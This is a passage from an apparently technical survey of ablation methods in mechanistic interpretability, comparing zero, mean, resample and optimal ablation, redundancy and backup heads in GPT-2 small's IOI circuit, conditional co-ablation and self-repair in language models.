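Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the current input, and spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one unit to tell them apart. If the unit's information is missing, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original prediction is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the unit receives its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

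Language models show the same effect. Pythia 2.8B can predict which of three sports a well-known athlete plays. Mean-ablating the units that retrieve the sport reduces accuracy to 33%, the level expected from guessing. Resample ablation reduces it to 0%, because the replacement value comes from an athlete who plays a different sport.

Spoofing can also be useful because the experimenter controls what differs between the two inputs. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) applied spoofing to factual statements such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups, one for each layer's attention heads and one for each layer's MLP. They replaced each group's output at the last token with its output on a donor prompt. They then measured the squared change in the logit difference and divided it by twice the variance of that difference over the prompts.

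The MLP in layer 0 scored 0.214 when the donor prompt had a different subject and a different kind of fact, but only 0.081 when the donor expressed the same kind of fact about another subject. The score of the attention heads in layer 9 fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor shared the subject, and changed little when it shared the kind of fact. So the MLP seems to carry information mostly about the kind of fact, and the attention heads mostly about the subject. The relative scores of the two groups therefore depend on the rule for choosing donors, even though every version counts as resample ablation.

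### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the information in a given unit. They argue that if two replacements both carry no information about the input but one causes more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing rather than missing information. The best measure of a unit's importance is therefore the smallest damage that any uninformative replacement can cause.

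A single constant can achieve this minimum. Let $g(c)$ be the average loss when the unit always outputs $c$. An uninformative replacement may be random, but it cannot depend on the input, so its average loss is a weighted average of values of $g$ and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. So the best constant does at least as well as any random replacement, including resampling. No general formula gives this constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so their scores are upper bounds on the true minimum.

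They compared the methods on IOI by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs and measuring the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. They also included replacement values from corrupted inputs, in which the original names are swapped for random ones.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Corrupted input | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.0035 |
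| Optimal damage as a share of this method's (median unit) | 11% | 33% | 18% | 89% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with corrupted-input scores | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.91 |

The ratios in the middle row compare zero, mean and resample ablation with optimal ablation rather than with each other. Optimal ablation does about 3 times less damage than mean ablation, 5.6 times less than resample ablation and 9 times less than zero ablation. The average damage from the three older methods differs by a factor of less than 1.5, but the spread is probably wider for a typical unit. Dividing these medians suggests that zero ablation does about three times as much damage as mean ablation, and that resample ablation does nearly twice as much, which is close to the factor of two in the worked example.

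Rank correlations matter more for stability than the size of the damage. Zero ablation is the outlier here too, with a correlation of 0.59 with corrupted-input scores, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation. We would expect this gap if zero ablation counts a unit's constant output towards its importance and the other two methods do not.

Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, so this result is not evidence in its favour. The informative findings are how much less damage it does and how well its ranking agrees with the corrupted-input ranking. Many researchers already consider the corrupted-input ranking the best available when a good corrupted prompt exists. Optimal ablation needs no such prompt, so it can be used on tasks for which nobody can construct one.

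Li and Janson also compared circuits by ablating everything outside them. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the lowest loss they could reach with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with corrupted inputs, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. They then compared circuits found by hand with circuits found by search. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found one. Under the other methods, searches found smaller circuits whose loss was 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods exaggerate the damage from ablation, but their argument depends on the assumption that the hand-found circuit contains the parts that matter.

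The choice of replacement also affects how concentrated importance appears to be. In another experiment, they hid the subject of a factual prompt from GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 48 layers, then restored the original output of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. When they hid the subject with random noise, the best five-layer window recovered 20.2%, and windows centred on layers 15–23 recovered 7.0% on average. When they hid it with an optimal constant, the best window, layers 30–34, recovered 42.6%, and windows centred on layers 15–23 recovered 1.7% on average. The peak was therefore about 3 times the average for these middle layers with noise and 25 times with the constant.

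Optimal ablation has its own drawbacks. Each unit needs a separate fitting run, and the best constant for one unit depends on which other units are missing. This rules out EAP and searches that test edges one at a time, because the constants would need refitting for every candidate circuit. A fitted constant can also replace part of what a unit contributes. If a unit only signals that the next word is a name, a constant can supply that signal, and the unit scores zero. This is the right result for someone who wants to know where the model processes information about the input, but a serious error for someone who plans to delete the unit without replacing it.

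### Where the choice changes a finding

In some cases, the choice of replacement determines whether a head appears important. One SAE feature in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B is active when a word or phrase appears for the second time within a short stretch of text. Zeroing head 3 in the same layer reduces the feature's activation by 57%, which makes the head look like its main source. Replacing the head's output with its mean raises the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changes it by more than about 14% under mean ablation. The two methods do not always conflict, since ablating head 6 reduces another feature in the same layer by about 30% under both. These results cover one layer of one model, so they are weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

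The number of units replaced at once makes a large difference. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and identified a small set of components for each prediction, each component being one neuron or one of the numbers in a head's output. In one test, he replaced the set and checked whether the prediction changed. In the other, he kept the set and replaced everything else.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
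|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when the set is removed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Prediction survives when only the set is kept | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The removal test varies by 7 percentage points and the keep-only test by 30. Oskin attributes the gap to contributions to a logit cancelling each other. In this model, the contributions against the predicted token are typically about 20 times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Zeroing everything outside the set removes these opposing contributions, so the prediction can survive for reasons unrelated to the set. The number of components replaced probably matters too, since the removal test replaces a few dozen and the keep-only test replaces nearly all of the model's 46,080.

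Despite the high figure for zero ablation, results obtained with zeros are not necessarily artefacts. Oskin also searched for the smallest set of components that could reproduce each prediction, once with the other components zeroed and once with them replaced by a linear estimate of what they would normally pass from layer to layer. The median set had 16 components with zeros and 18 with the estimate. Small sufficient sets therefore exist under both conditions, though they may contain different components.

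Faithfulness also depends on whether heads or edges are ablated. The published IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness comes from ablating the heads outside it. Ablating the edges outside it gives close to 150%, meaning the isolated circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the whole model's does. Edge ablation is arguably the proper test because the circuit's description lists specific edges, and by that test the circuit matches the whole model much less closely.

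A good circuit-finding algorithm can also look bad if it uses a different ablation method from the one used to define the correct circuit. Researchers sometimes test these algorithms on Tracr models, small transformers compiled from a known program, so that the correct circuit is known in advance. In one such comparison, the correct circuit consisted of the edges needed under zero ablation, while the algorithms searched with resample ablation. Some of the information the program used was the same in every input, so resampling did not remove it. The algorithms therefore omitted edges that were needed under zero ablation, and they appeared to perform rather poorly. When the correct circuits and the search used the same kind of ablation, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

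### Where the methods agree

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, report apparently strong evidence of agreement. They studied seven open models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical patterns. Their units are individual coordinates of the residual stream after each layer. For each pattern, they selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these units together and measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in new pairs.

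The drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988–0.999 in models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral families, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that average activations in the highly correlated models were on the order of 0.0001 or less, while those in GPT-2 often differed significantly from zero. Mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation when the mean is almost zero, so the near-perfect correlations are not surprising.

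These correlations are limited evidence about rankings because they compare the effects of ablating whole sets of units rather than the order of individual units. The paper also describes the mean as pooled across all units in all layers, so a unit whose own average was far from zero could still have received a replacement close to zero.

The comparison with random units is less reassuring because its result depends on the ablation method. Under zero ablation, the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, and random units lowered it by 1.68. Under mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82 points, so the advantage of the selected units shrank from about 6 points to 2. The change presumably comes mainly from GPT-2 and Gemma, because the two ablations are nearly identical in the other models. The mean-ablation figures alone would give much less reason to think that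 the selected units were special.

The experiment on factual statements allows a more direct comparison of rankings, because Guo and colleagues scored all 24 groups in GPT-2 small with donor values, zeros and means, using the same squared measure each time. The MLP in layer 0 came first under all three methods. It scored 0.170 with donor values, 0.103 with means and, by subtraction from the differences they report, 0.078 with zeros. The attention heads in layer 9 came second under mean ablation with 0.027, so the MLP's lead was large enough to keep it first despite considerable changes in the scores.

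In the main text of the same paper, however, this MLP ranks 9th out of 24 under zero ablation. The scores were probably averaged differently. A conventional ablation score averages signed changes, so a unit that raises the logit difference on some prompts and lowers it on others can score near zero. Squaring each change before averaging prevents this cancellation. If so, the change in averaging moved the MLP eight places, and the change in replacement value did not move it.

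Guo and colleagues also derive a version of the formulas in the worked example. Under their assumptions, the donor score depends on the variance of a unit's contribution, while the zero score depends on the variance plus the squared mean. Apart from error terms, the donor score can therefore be at most twice the zero score. The measured ratio for the MLP in layer 0 exceeded that limit in both GPT-2 small (2.31) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (5.37). Guo and colleagues also call mean ablation gentler than zero ablation, although their figures imply that mean ablation did more damage to both of the groups they examine most closely. The formulas help explain why the methods differ, but real networks are too nonlinear for the formulas to predict reliably which method will give the higher score.

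### Gradient rankings and ablation rankings

Researchers also rank units by gradients without estimating an ablation. Under a common pruning rule, a component matters if the training loss has a large gradient with respect to its weights. In *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, Ye (2026) compared this rule with mean ablation in small transformers with 16 heads and 4 MLPs. Ye trained ten networks to reverse a list of numbers and ten to sort one, each from a different training seed. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and Ye measured both kinds of importance on longer lists, where the networks made some mistakes.

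The two rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting. Across the ten sorting networks, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.73. With only 20 components, two unrelated rankings often correlate at 0.3 or more in either direction, so part of this range is probably noise, but noise is less likely to explain the lower average for sorting.

In the sorting network with the correlation of −0.11, Ye removed two components that had low gradients but high ablation scores, and accuracy on longer lists fell from 65% to 33%. Removing two components with high gradients but low ablation scores raised it to 68.5%. This pattern was not general. When Ye removed high-gradient, low-importance components from nine sorting networks and tested them on lists of the lengths used in training, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9 percentage points to a loss of 39.

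This result is weak evidence about the accuracy of attribution patching methods such as EAP, which use gradients with respect to activations to approximate an ablation score. Ye's gradients measure how quickly the loss changes with the weights and do not approximate any ablation. Weight gradients also tend to shrink during training as the loss approaches a minimum, even for components that the network depends on. Their low correlation with ablation is therefore a good reason to distrust them as a measure of importance.

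### When the choice should matter

Zero and mean ablation should give the most different scores for units with a large constant output. A researcher can check for this with little compute by recording each unit's output over the dataset and comparing its squared mean with its variance. If the means are negligible, the two methods will give almost the same scores. If some units have large means, their zero-ablation ranks may reflect a constant that carries no information about the input.

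Mean and resample ablation should rank units similarly when the network responds roughly linearly over the range of each unit's outputs. The rankings should diverge when a unit switches between a few distinct states, because the mean then falls between states that later layers treat very differently. Optimal ablation is most justified here, since it does not assume that the mean is a neutral value.

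The choice of replacement value matters more in keep-only tests than in single-unit removals, and a faithfulness score means little without it. For pruning, zero ablation measures the effect of the planned deletion. If an engineer can add a constant to the layer in place of the deleted unit, mean or optimal ablation is the better test, because the constant adds almost no overhead and may prevent most of the damage.

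Whether donor values or zeros do more damage can depend on the task, even in the same network. For the MLP in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Guo and colleagues found that donor values did more damage than zeros on factual statements but less on IOI.

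## Redundant units and the limits of removing one at a time

Single ablation measures the effect of removing one unit while all the others stay in place, whatever replacement value the researcher chooses. If another unit can serve the same function, the measured effect is small, and an important unit can rank near the bottom beside units that do nothing.

### Redundancy, irrelevance and self-repair

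Units are redundant when each can do the same job without the others, so removing one has little effect as long as another remains. Removing an irrelevant unit has little effect no matter which other units are missing. Single ablation cannot distinguish redundant units from irrelevant ones, because the difference appears only after other units have been removed.

In self-repair, later units change their outputs after an ablation and offset part of the damage. Redundancy does not require any change, since two units may always write the same information to a later layer that needs only one copy. A backup head could therefore either switch on after an ablation or have been active all along, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines which is the case in the IOI circuit.

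Redundancy also depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but they expect more overlap on a narrow task. Two heads that behave differently on general text can do the same job on IOI sentences.

### Two copies and a minor unit

Suppose a network's output is 1 if either of two units, A and B, is on, and a third unit C adds 0.1:

$$y = \max(A, B) + 0.1\,C$$

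Units A, B and C are all on, and ablation switches a unit off. Removing either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged because the other is still on. Removing C lowers the output by 0.1. Single ablation therefore ranks C first, although C supplies only an eleventh of the output and removing A and B together lowers it by 1.

An interaction term measures what the single scores miss. If $\Delta(M)$ is the drop in output from removing a set of units $M$, the interaction between A and B is

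$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\})$$

which equals 1 here. The interaction between A and C is 0, because their effects simply add up. If the output were 1 only when A and B were both on, removing either would cost 1 and removing both would still cost 1, for an interaction of −1. A positive interaction thus suggests that two units overlap, and a negative one that they depend on each other.

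In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions between units in GPT-2 small. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the score compared the logits of later years with those of earlier ones. Removing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The MLP in layer 0 had negative interactions with each of the next three MLPs, as expected if those MLPs rely on its output.

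Larger sets also have interaction terms, each defined as the part of the set's effect that the single effects and smaller interactions don't explain. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets, so nobody can measure every set.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, compress all the interactions into one score per unit. The Shapley value of unit $u$ is the average cost of removing it over every order in which one could remove all $n$ units:

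$$\phi_u = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\Delta(P_u^{\pi} \cup \{u\}) - \Delta(P_u^{\pi})\big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the removal orders, and $P_u^{\pi}$ is the set of units removed before $u$. Removing A has an effect of 1 if B is already gone and 0 otherwise. B comes before A in half of the orders, so A's value is 0.5. B's value is also 0.5, and C's is 0.1. The three values add up to 1.1, the effect of removing all three units.

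Shapley values rank A and B above C, but they still depend on the number of copies. If eleven units could each do A's job, each would get 1/11, or about 0.09, and C would rank first again. Computing exact values also requires testing every subset of units, so in a large network a researcher has to estimate them by sampling orders in which to remove units. Most steps in a sampled order remove a unit from a network that has already lost many others, so the effect may be weak evidence of how the intact network works.

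### Training runs with different numbers of copies

Now suppose someone retrains the network from another seed, and it learns only one copy of the main unit, so A does the job alone and B does nothing.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two copies, Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| One copy, single ablation | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One copy, Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

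Under single ablation, A ranks joint last in the network with the spare copy and first in the network without it. Both rankings are accurate, and the networks compute the output in the same way apart from the spare copy. Neither more data nor a better method of matching units between networks would make the rankings agree. A low rank correlation between two training runs is therefore weak evidence that the runs learned different mechanisms.

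Real networks also seem to differ in how redundant they are. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) again selected components with high gradients but low ablation scores, this time in ten sorting networks trained from different seeds. Removing these components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The joint drop ranged from 10 to 73 points, and in two networks accuracy fell to zero. In another network, removing components one at a time lowered accuracy by 9 points and removing them together lowered it by 14, which suggests little redundancy.

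Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times the individual one. That ratio overstates the interaction if the individual figure is an average per component, because removing several components should have a larger effect than removing one even when their effects just add. The selected components also differ between networks, so some of the range may come from which components were selected.

### The IOI backup heads

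The best-known example of redundancy in a language model is in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced all three name movers with their mean outputs, the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the name movers removed, they searched again for heads that act directly on the output. Eight heads outside the known groups had an effect above 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary, and they labelled these heads the backup name movers.

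Four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to the right name and copy it, like the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and head 9.7 attends to the wrong name's second mention and lowers the model's score for that name.

Gong and colleagues measured the redundancy by zeroing heads on prompts from a single template, where the intact logit difference was 2.57.

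| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The redundancy is between the two groups. Removing either group alone lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.30, so the interaction between them is 0.72, more than half of the joint damage. Neither group shows much redundancy within itself, since the joint effect of its heads is close to the sum of their single effects. With all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answer.

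The backups account for only part of the compensation. Gong and colleagues added up each group of heads' direct contribution towards the right name. When the name movers, which had contributed 2.52, were removed, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of this second increase probably comes from the two negative heads, which normally push against the right name. Wang and colleagues found that both opposed it less after the name movers were removed, and that head 10.7 began to favour it.

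*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports the same kind of backup when whole groups of heads are missing, and an effect of the opposite sign for the two negative heads. The interaction between the name movers and the negative heads ranked first among the interactions between groups, ahead of the one between the name movers and their backups.

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even if it leaves out the backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backups or the negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of their 26-head circuit. They therefore proposed a second test, completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The smaller circuit failed this test when they removed whole groups of heads. The 26-head circuit passed with the same groups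 removed, but a search for the worst sets of heads to remove found gaps of up to 3.09 between it and the full model, or 87% of the original logit difference.

### Removing a unit and restoring it

Restoring units one at a time can expose redundancy without removing groups. The researcher starts from a corrupted input, restores one unit to its value on the original prompt and measures how much of the behaviour returns. In the worked example, all three units start switched off. Switching on A or B alone gives 1, and switching on C alone gives 0.1, so both copies rank above the minor unit.

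Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on IOI both by restoring it and by removing it, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Head 9.9 ranked 1st when restored (with a score of 2.575) and 12th when removed (0.294). Head 9.6 ranked 2nd when restored and 142nd when removed. The four backup heads that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th when restored and between 15th and 128th when removed.

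Restoring has the opposite weakness, because it misses units that need other units to work. Nine heads that help detect a repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when removed, but between 19th and 139th when restored. Restoring one of them into a prompt without a repeated name has little effect, because the heads that would use its signal are still processing that prompt.

Over all 144 heads, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.51. The correlation rose to 0.92 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the names, and to 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that three quantities limit the gap between the effects of removing and restoring a unit: how far the unit's output moves, how far the signals that bypass it move, and how sharply the later computation curves. Similar prompts keep the first two small. The rankings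 can agree and still be incomplete, since with swapped names both would leave out heads that can be found with the three-name prompts.

The same experiments suggest that the word "backup" does not fit all of these heads well. If a head is redundant with the name movers, removing it should hurt performance more once the name movers have been removed. For three of the four backups that resemble name movers, the effect of removal changed by at most 0.02. The largest changes were in heads that behave differently from name movers. The effect of removing head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

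### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this comparison into a ranking method called conditional co-ablation. The analyst starts with a main set of units that they already believe performs the task, then uses the method to find other units whose importance grows when the main set is removed. For IOI, the main set is the three name movers, and the candidates are the other 141 heads.

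1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits $z_0$ and probabilities $p_0$ for the next token.
2. Remove one candidate $u$, and record the change in the logits, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
3. Remove the whole main set $S$ and record the new logits $z_S$.
4. Remove $u$ as well, and record the further change, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$.
5. Convert each change into a size $\mathcal{E}$, and subtract:

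$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

6. Rank the candidates from the largest growth to the smallest.

The size $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit change across the vocabulary, weighted by $p_0$ and averaged over the prompts. A shift common to all logits doesn't change the probabilities, and it adds nothing to the variance. The method needs no correct answers or gradients. For IOI, it takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus one with the model intact.

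In the worked example, with A as the main set, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 and C's stays at 0.1. Subtraction removes the importance a unit already had, so C drops out of the ranking even though it contributes to the output.

The case for conditioning on the main set rests on a small constructed network. Let $q$ be 1 when the main set is present and 0 when it is missing. Let $b$ be a backup and $n$ an irrelevant unit, both with activation 1. The logits are

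$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is the direction of the right answer. The bracket is the same "either one is enough" rule as in the example. While $q = 1$, it equals 1 whatever the backup does. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, which does not appear in the formula. Any score computed from a unit's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give $b$ and $n$ the same value. Once the main set is gone, $q = 0$, and removing $b$ deletes $w$ while removing $n$ still does nothing.

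This proves that such scores can fail, but not that they usually do. It also covers only information about one unit at a time. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely each head's output size tracked that of the name movers across prompts. They found that this ranking worked almost as well as their own method, without removing anything.

### How well it finds the backups

The main test was whether the eight documented backup heads ranked high, as measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

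| Ranking of the 141 heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with matched wrong main sets | 0.40 |

For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so general damage to the model is not enough to explain the result. Depth does not explain it either, because all eight backups are in the last three layers and the method still reached 0.909 among the heads in those layers, compared with 0.691 for single ablation.

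Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups. The advantage of conditional co-ablation over single ablation depends on the replacement value. With mean instead of zero ablation, the AUC improved to 0.753 for single ablation and 0.974 for conditional co-ablation.

The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues addressed this by building a second list from attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. On these five heads, three of which are documented backups, their method scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

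Evidence from other models is weaker because they have no documented backups. Gong and colleagues tested eight models of 160 million to 8 billion parameters on repeated sequences of random tokens. Each method chose ten heads to remove in addition to the model's four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more additional damage than removing random heads in all eight models. The average factor was 6.7, though one model with a factor of 22.5 raised it considerably. The best gradient method averaged 6.9, and single ablation did better than conditional co-ablation in three of the models.

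A further test on GPT-2 small removed a main set, then fixed each head's output at its value in the intact model to measure how much of the recovery depended on that head's response. Across four kinds of main set, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with the method's scores. The method works very well on the documented IOI backups, but its scores only weakly predict which heads compensate in general.

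### Choosing the main set

Conditional co-ablation cannot find the main set, so the analyst has to choose it. On IOI, wrongly including one extra head lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.92, and including four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving out name movers did little harm, and the strongest one alone was enough for an AUC of 0.94.

That tolerance may not extend to more complete redundancy. If three units could each do a job perfectly, supplying one of them as the main set would not reveal the other two, because removing either would still leave one that does the job. The analyst would have to supply two of the three, and single ablation can't help choose them because all three score zero.

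Head types known from one model may not show which heads matter in another. In Pythia 1B, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) identified heads with the attention pattern of name movers, but removing them raised IOI accuracy by 7 percentage points. Removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82 points. The paper still finds that the heads with the name-mover pattern are part of a redundant route through the late layers. OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, relies mainly on the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. An analyst who chose heads in either model by matching the roles in GPT-2 small's main set would probably start with the wrong ones.

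The weights may offer a better starting point. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads using the weights alone. In six models from three families, the paper compares removing five induction heads, removing the rest of their group and removing the whole group. The damage from removing the whole group did not equal the sum of the damage from removing its two parts, which suggests that the groups contain redundant heads that removing one head at a time would miss. A group found this way narrows the search, but the analyst still has to decide which of its members to treat as the main set.

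## Self-repair after ablation

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small keeps most of its performance on IOI after its name mover heads are ablated, partly because other heads then contribute more. Later studies found similar compensation in larger models and on ordinary text. Researchers agree that compensation happens, but not on whether later units switch on to replace a missing unit or just stop counteracting it.

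### Direct and total effects

A unit can affect the output in two ways. The term it adds to the residual stream changes the logits directly through the final matrix, and it also changes the outputs of later units that take it as input. The direct effect (DE) is the amount that the unit's own term adds to the logit of the correct token. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the changes in later units.

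Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta$ means the value after ablation minus the value before. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, the result would be $-0.2$, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage, since later units must be working worse without the head's signal.

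The measure gives only the net result, so it is zero if some later units make up 0.3 and others lose 0.3. It also doesn't identify a cause, because any change between the ablated unit and the output contributes to the gap.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects for every attention layer and MLP in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. They used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next token.

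For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes both a layer's own contribution and the signal it passes to later layers.

McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two changes. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. The second change was in the late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, a behavior the researchers call erasure. When an attention layer that promoted the token was removed, these MLPs lowered the logit less.

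At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of its variance, though the repair was incomplete. After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from attention, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs that erased less.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

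They also gave an example of why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. Suppose a unit outputs $x$ and a later unit adds $f$, so the result is $y = x + f$. If the later unit always cancels the first, $f = -x$ and $y$ is 0 whether or not the first unit is present. If the later unit is a true backup, $f$ is 0 while the first unit is present and equals the missing value when it is ablated, so $y$ keeps its normal value. Ablating the first unit changes nothing in either case, but in the intact network its output is cancelled in the first case and supplies the whole result in the second.

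### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on text from The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. They used a million tokens for most of the smaller models. Because a head usually matters for few tokens, they focused on the 2% of tokens for which its direct effect was largest.

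Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, which was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. When one head in Pythia-410M was ablated, later parts of the network sometimes repaired almost nothing and sometimes added more than the head had contributed, which raised the correct token's logit. Another head had large direct effects with no clear relation to the damage from removing it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

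The first mechanism needs no response from another head or neuron. It is the rescaling that Oskin describes, in which a smaller residual stream leads the final normalisation, called LayerNorm, to inflate the remaining logits. If LayerNorm divides the stream by $S$ before ablation and by $S'$ afterwards, and no other unit responds, the logit of the right token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

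If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

In one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been contributing positively to it.

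Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm contributes about 30% on average, but this figure is rough. They divided the LayerNorm repair by the head's direct effect but also describe the result as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme.

The second mechanism is a version of the MLP erasure in Chinchilla that occurs in individual neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet on over 40% of the selected tokens, the neuron in the last layer that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

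Choosing the most helpful neurons separately for each token inflates such figures. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after an ablation, in directions that largely cancel. The helpful neurons also differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

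### Ablation as a dose

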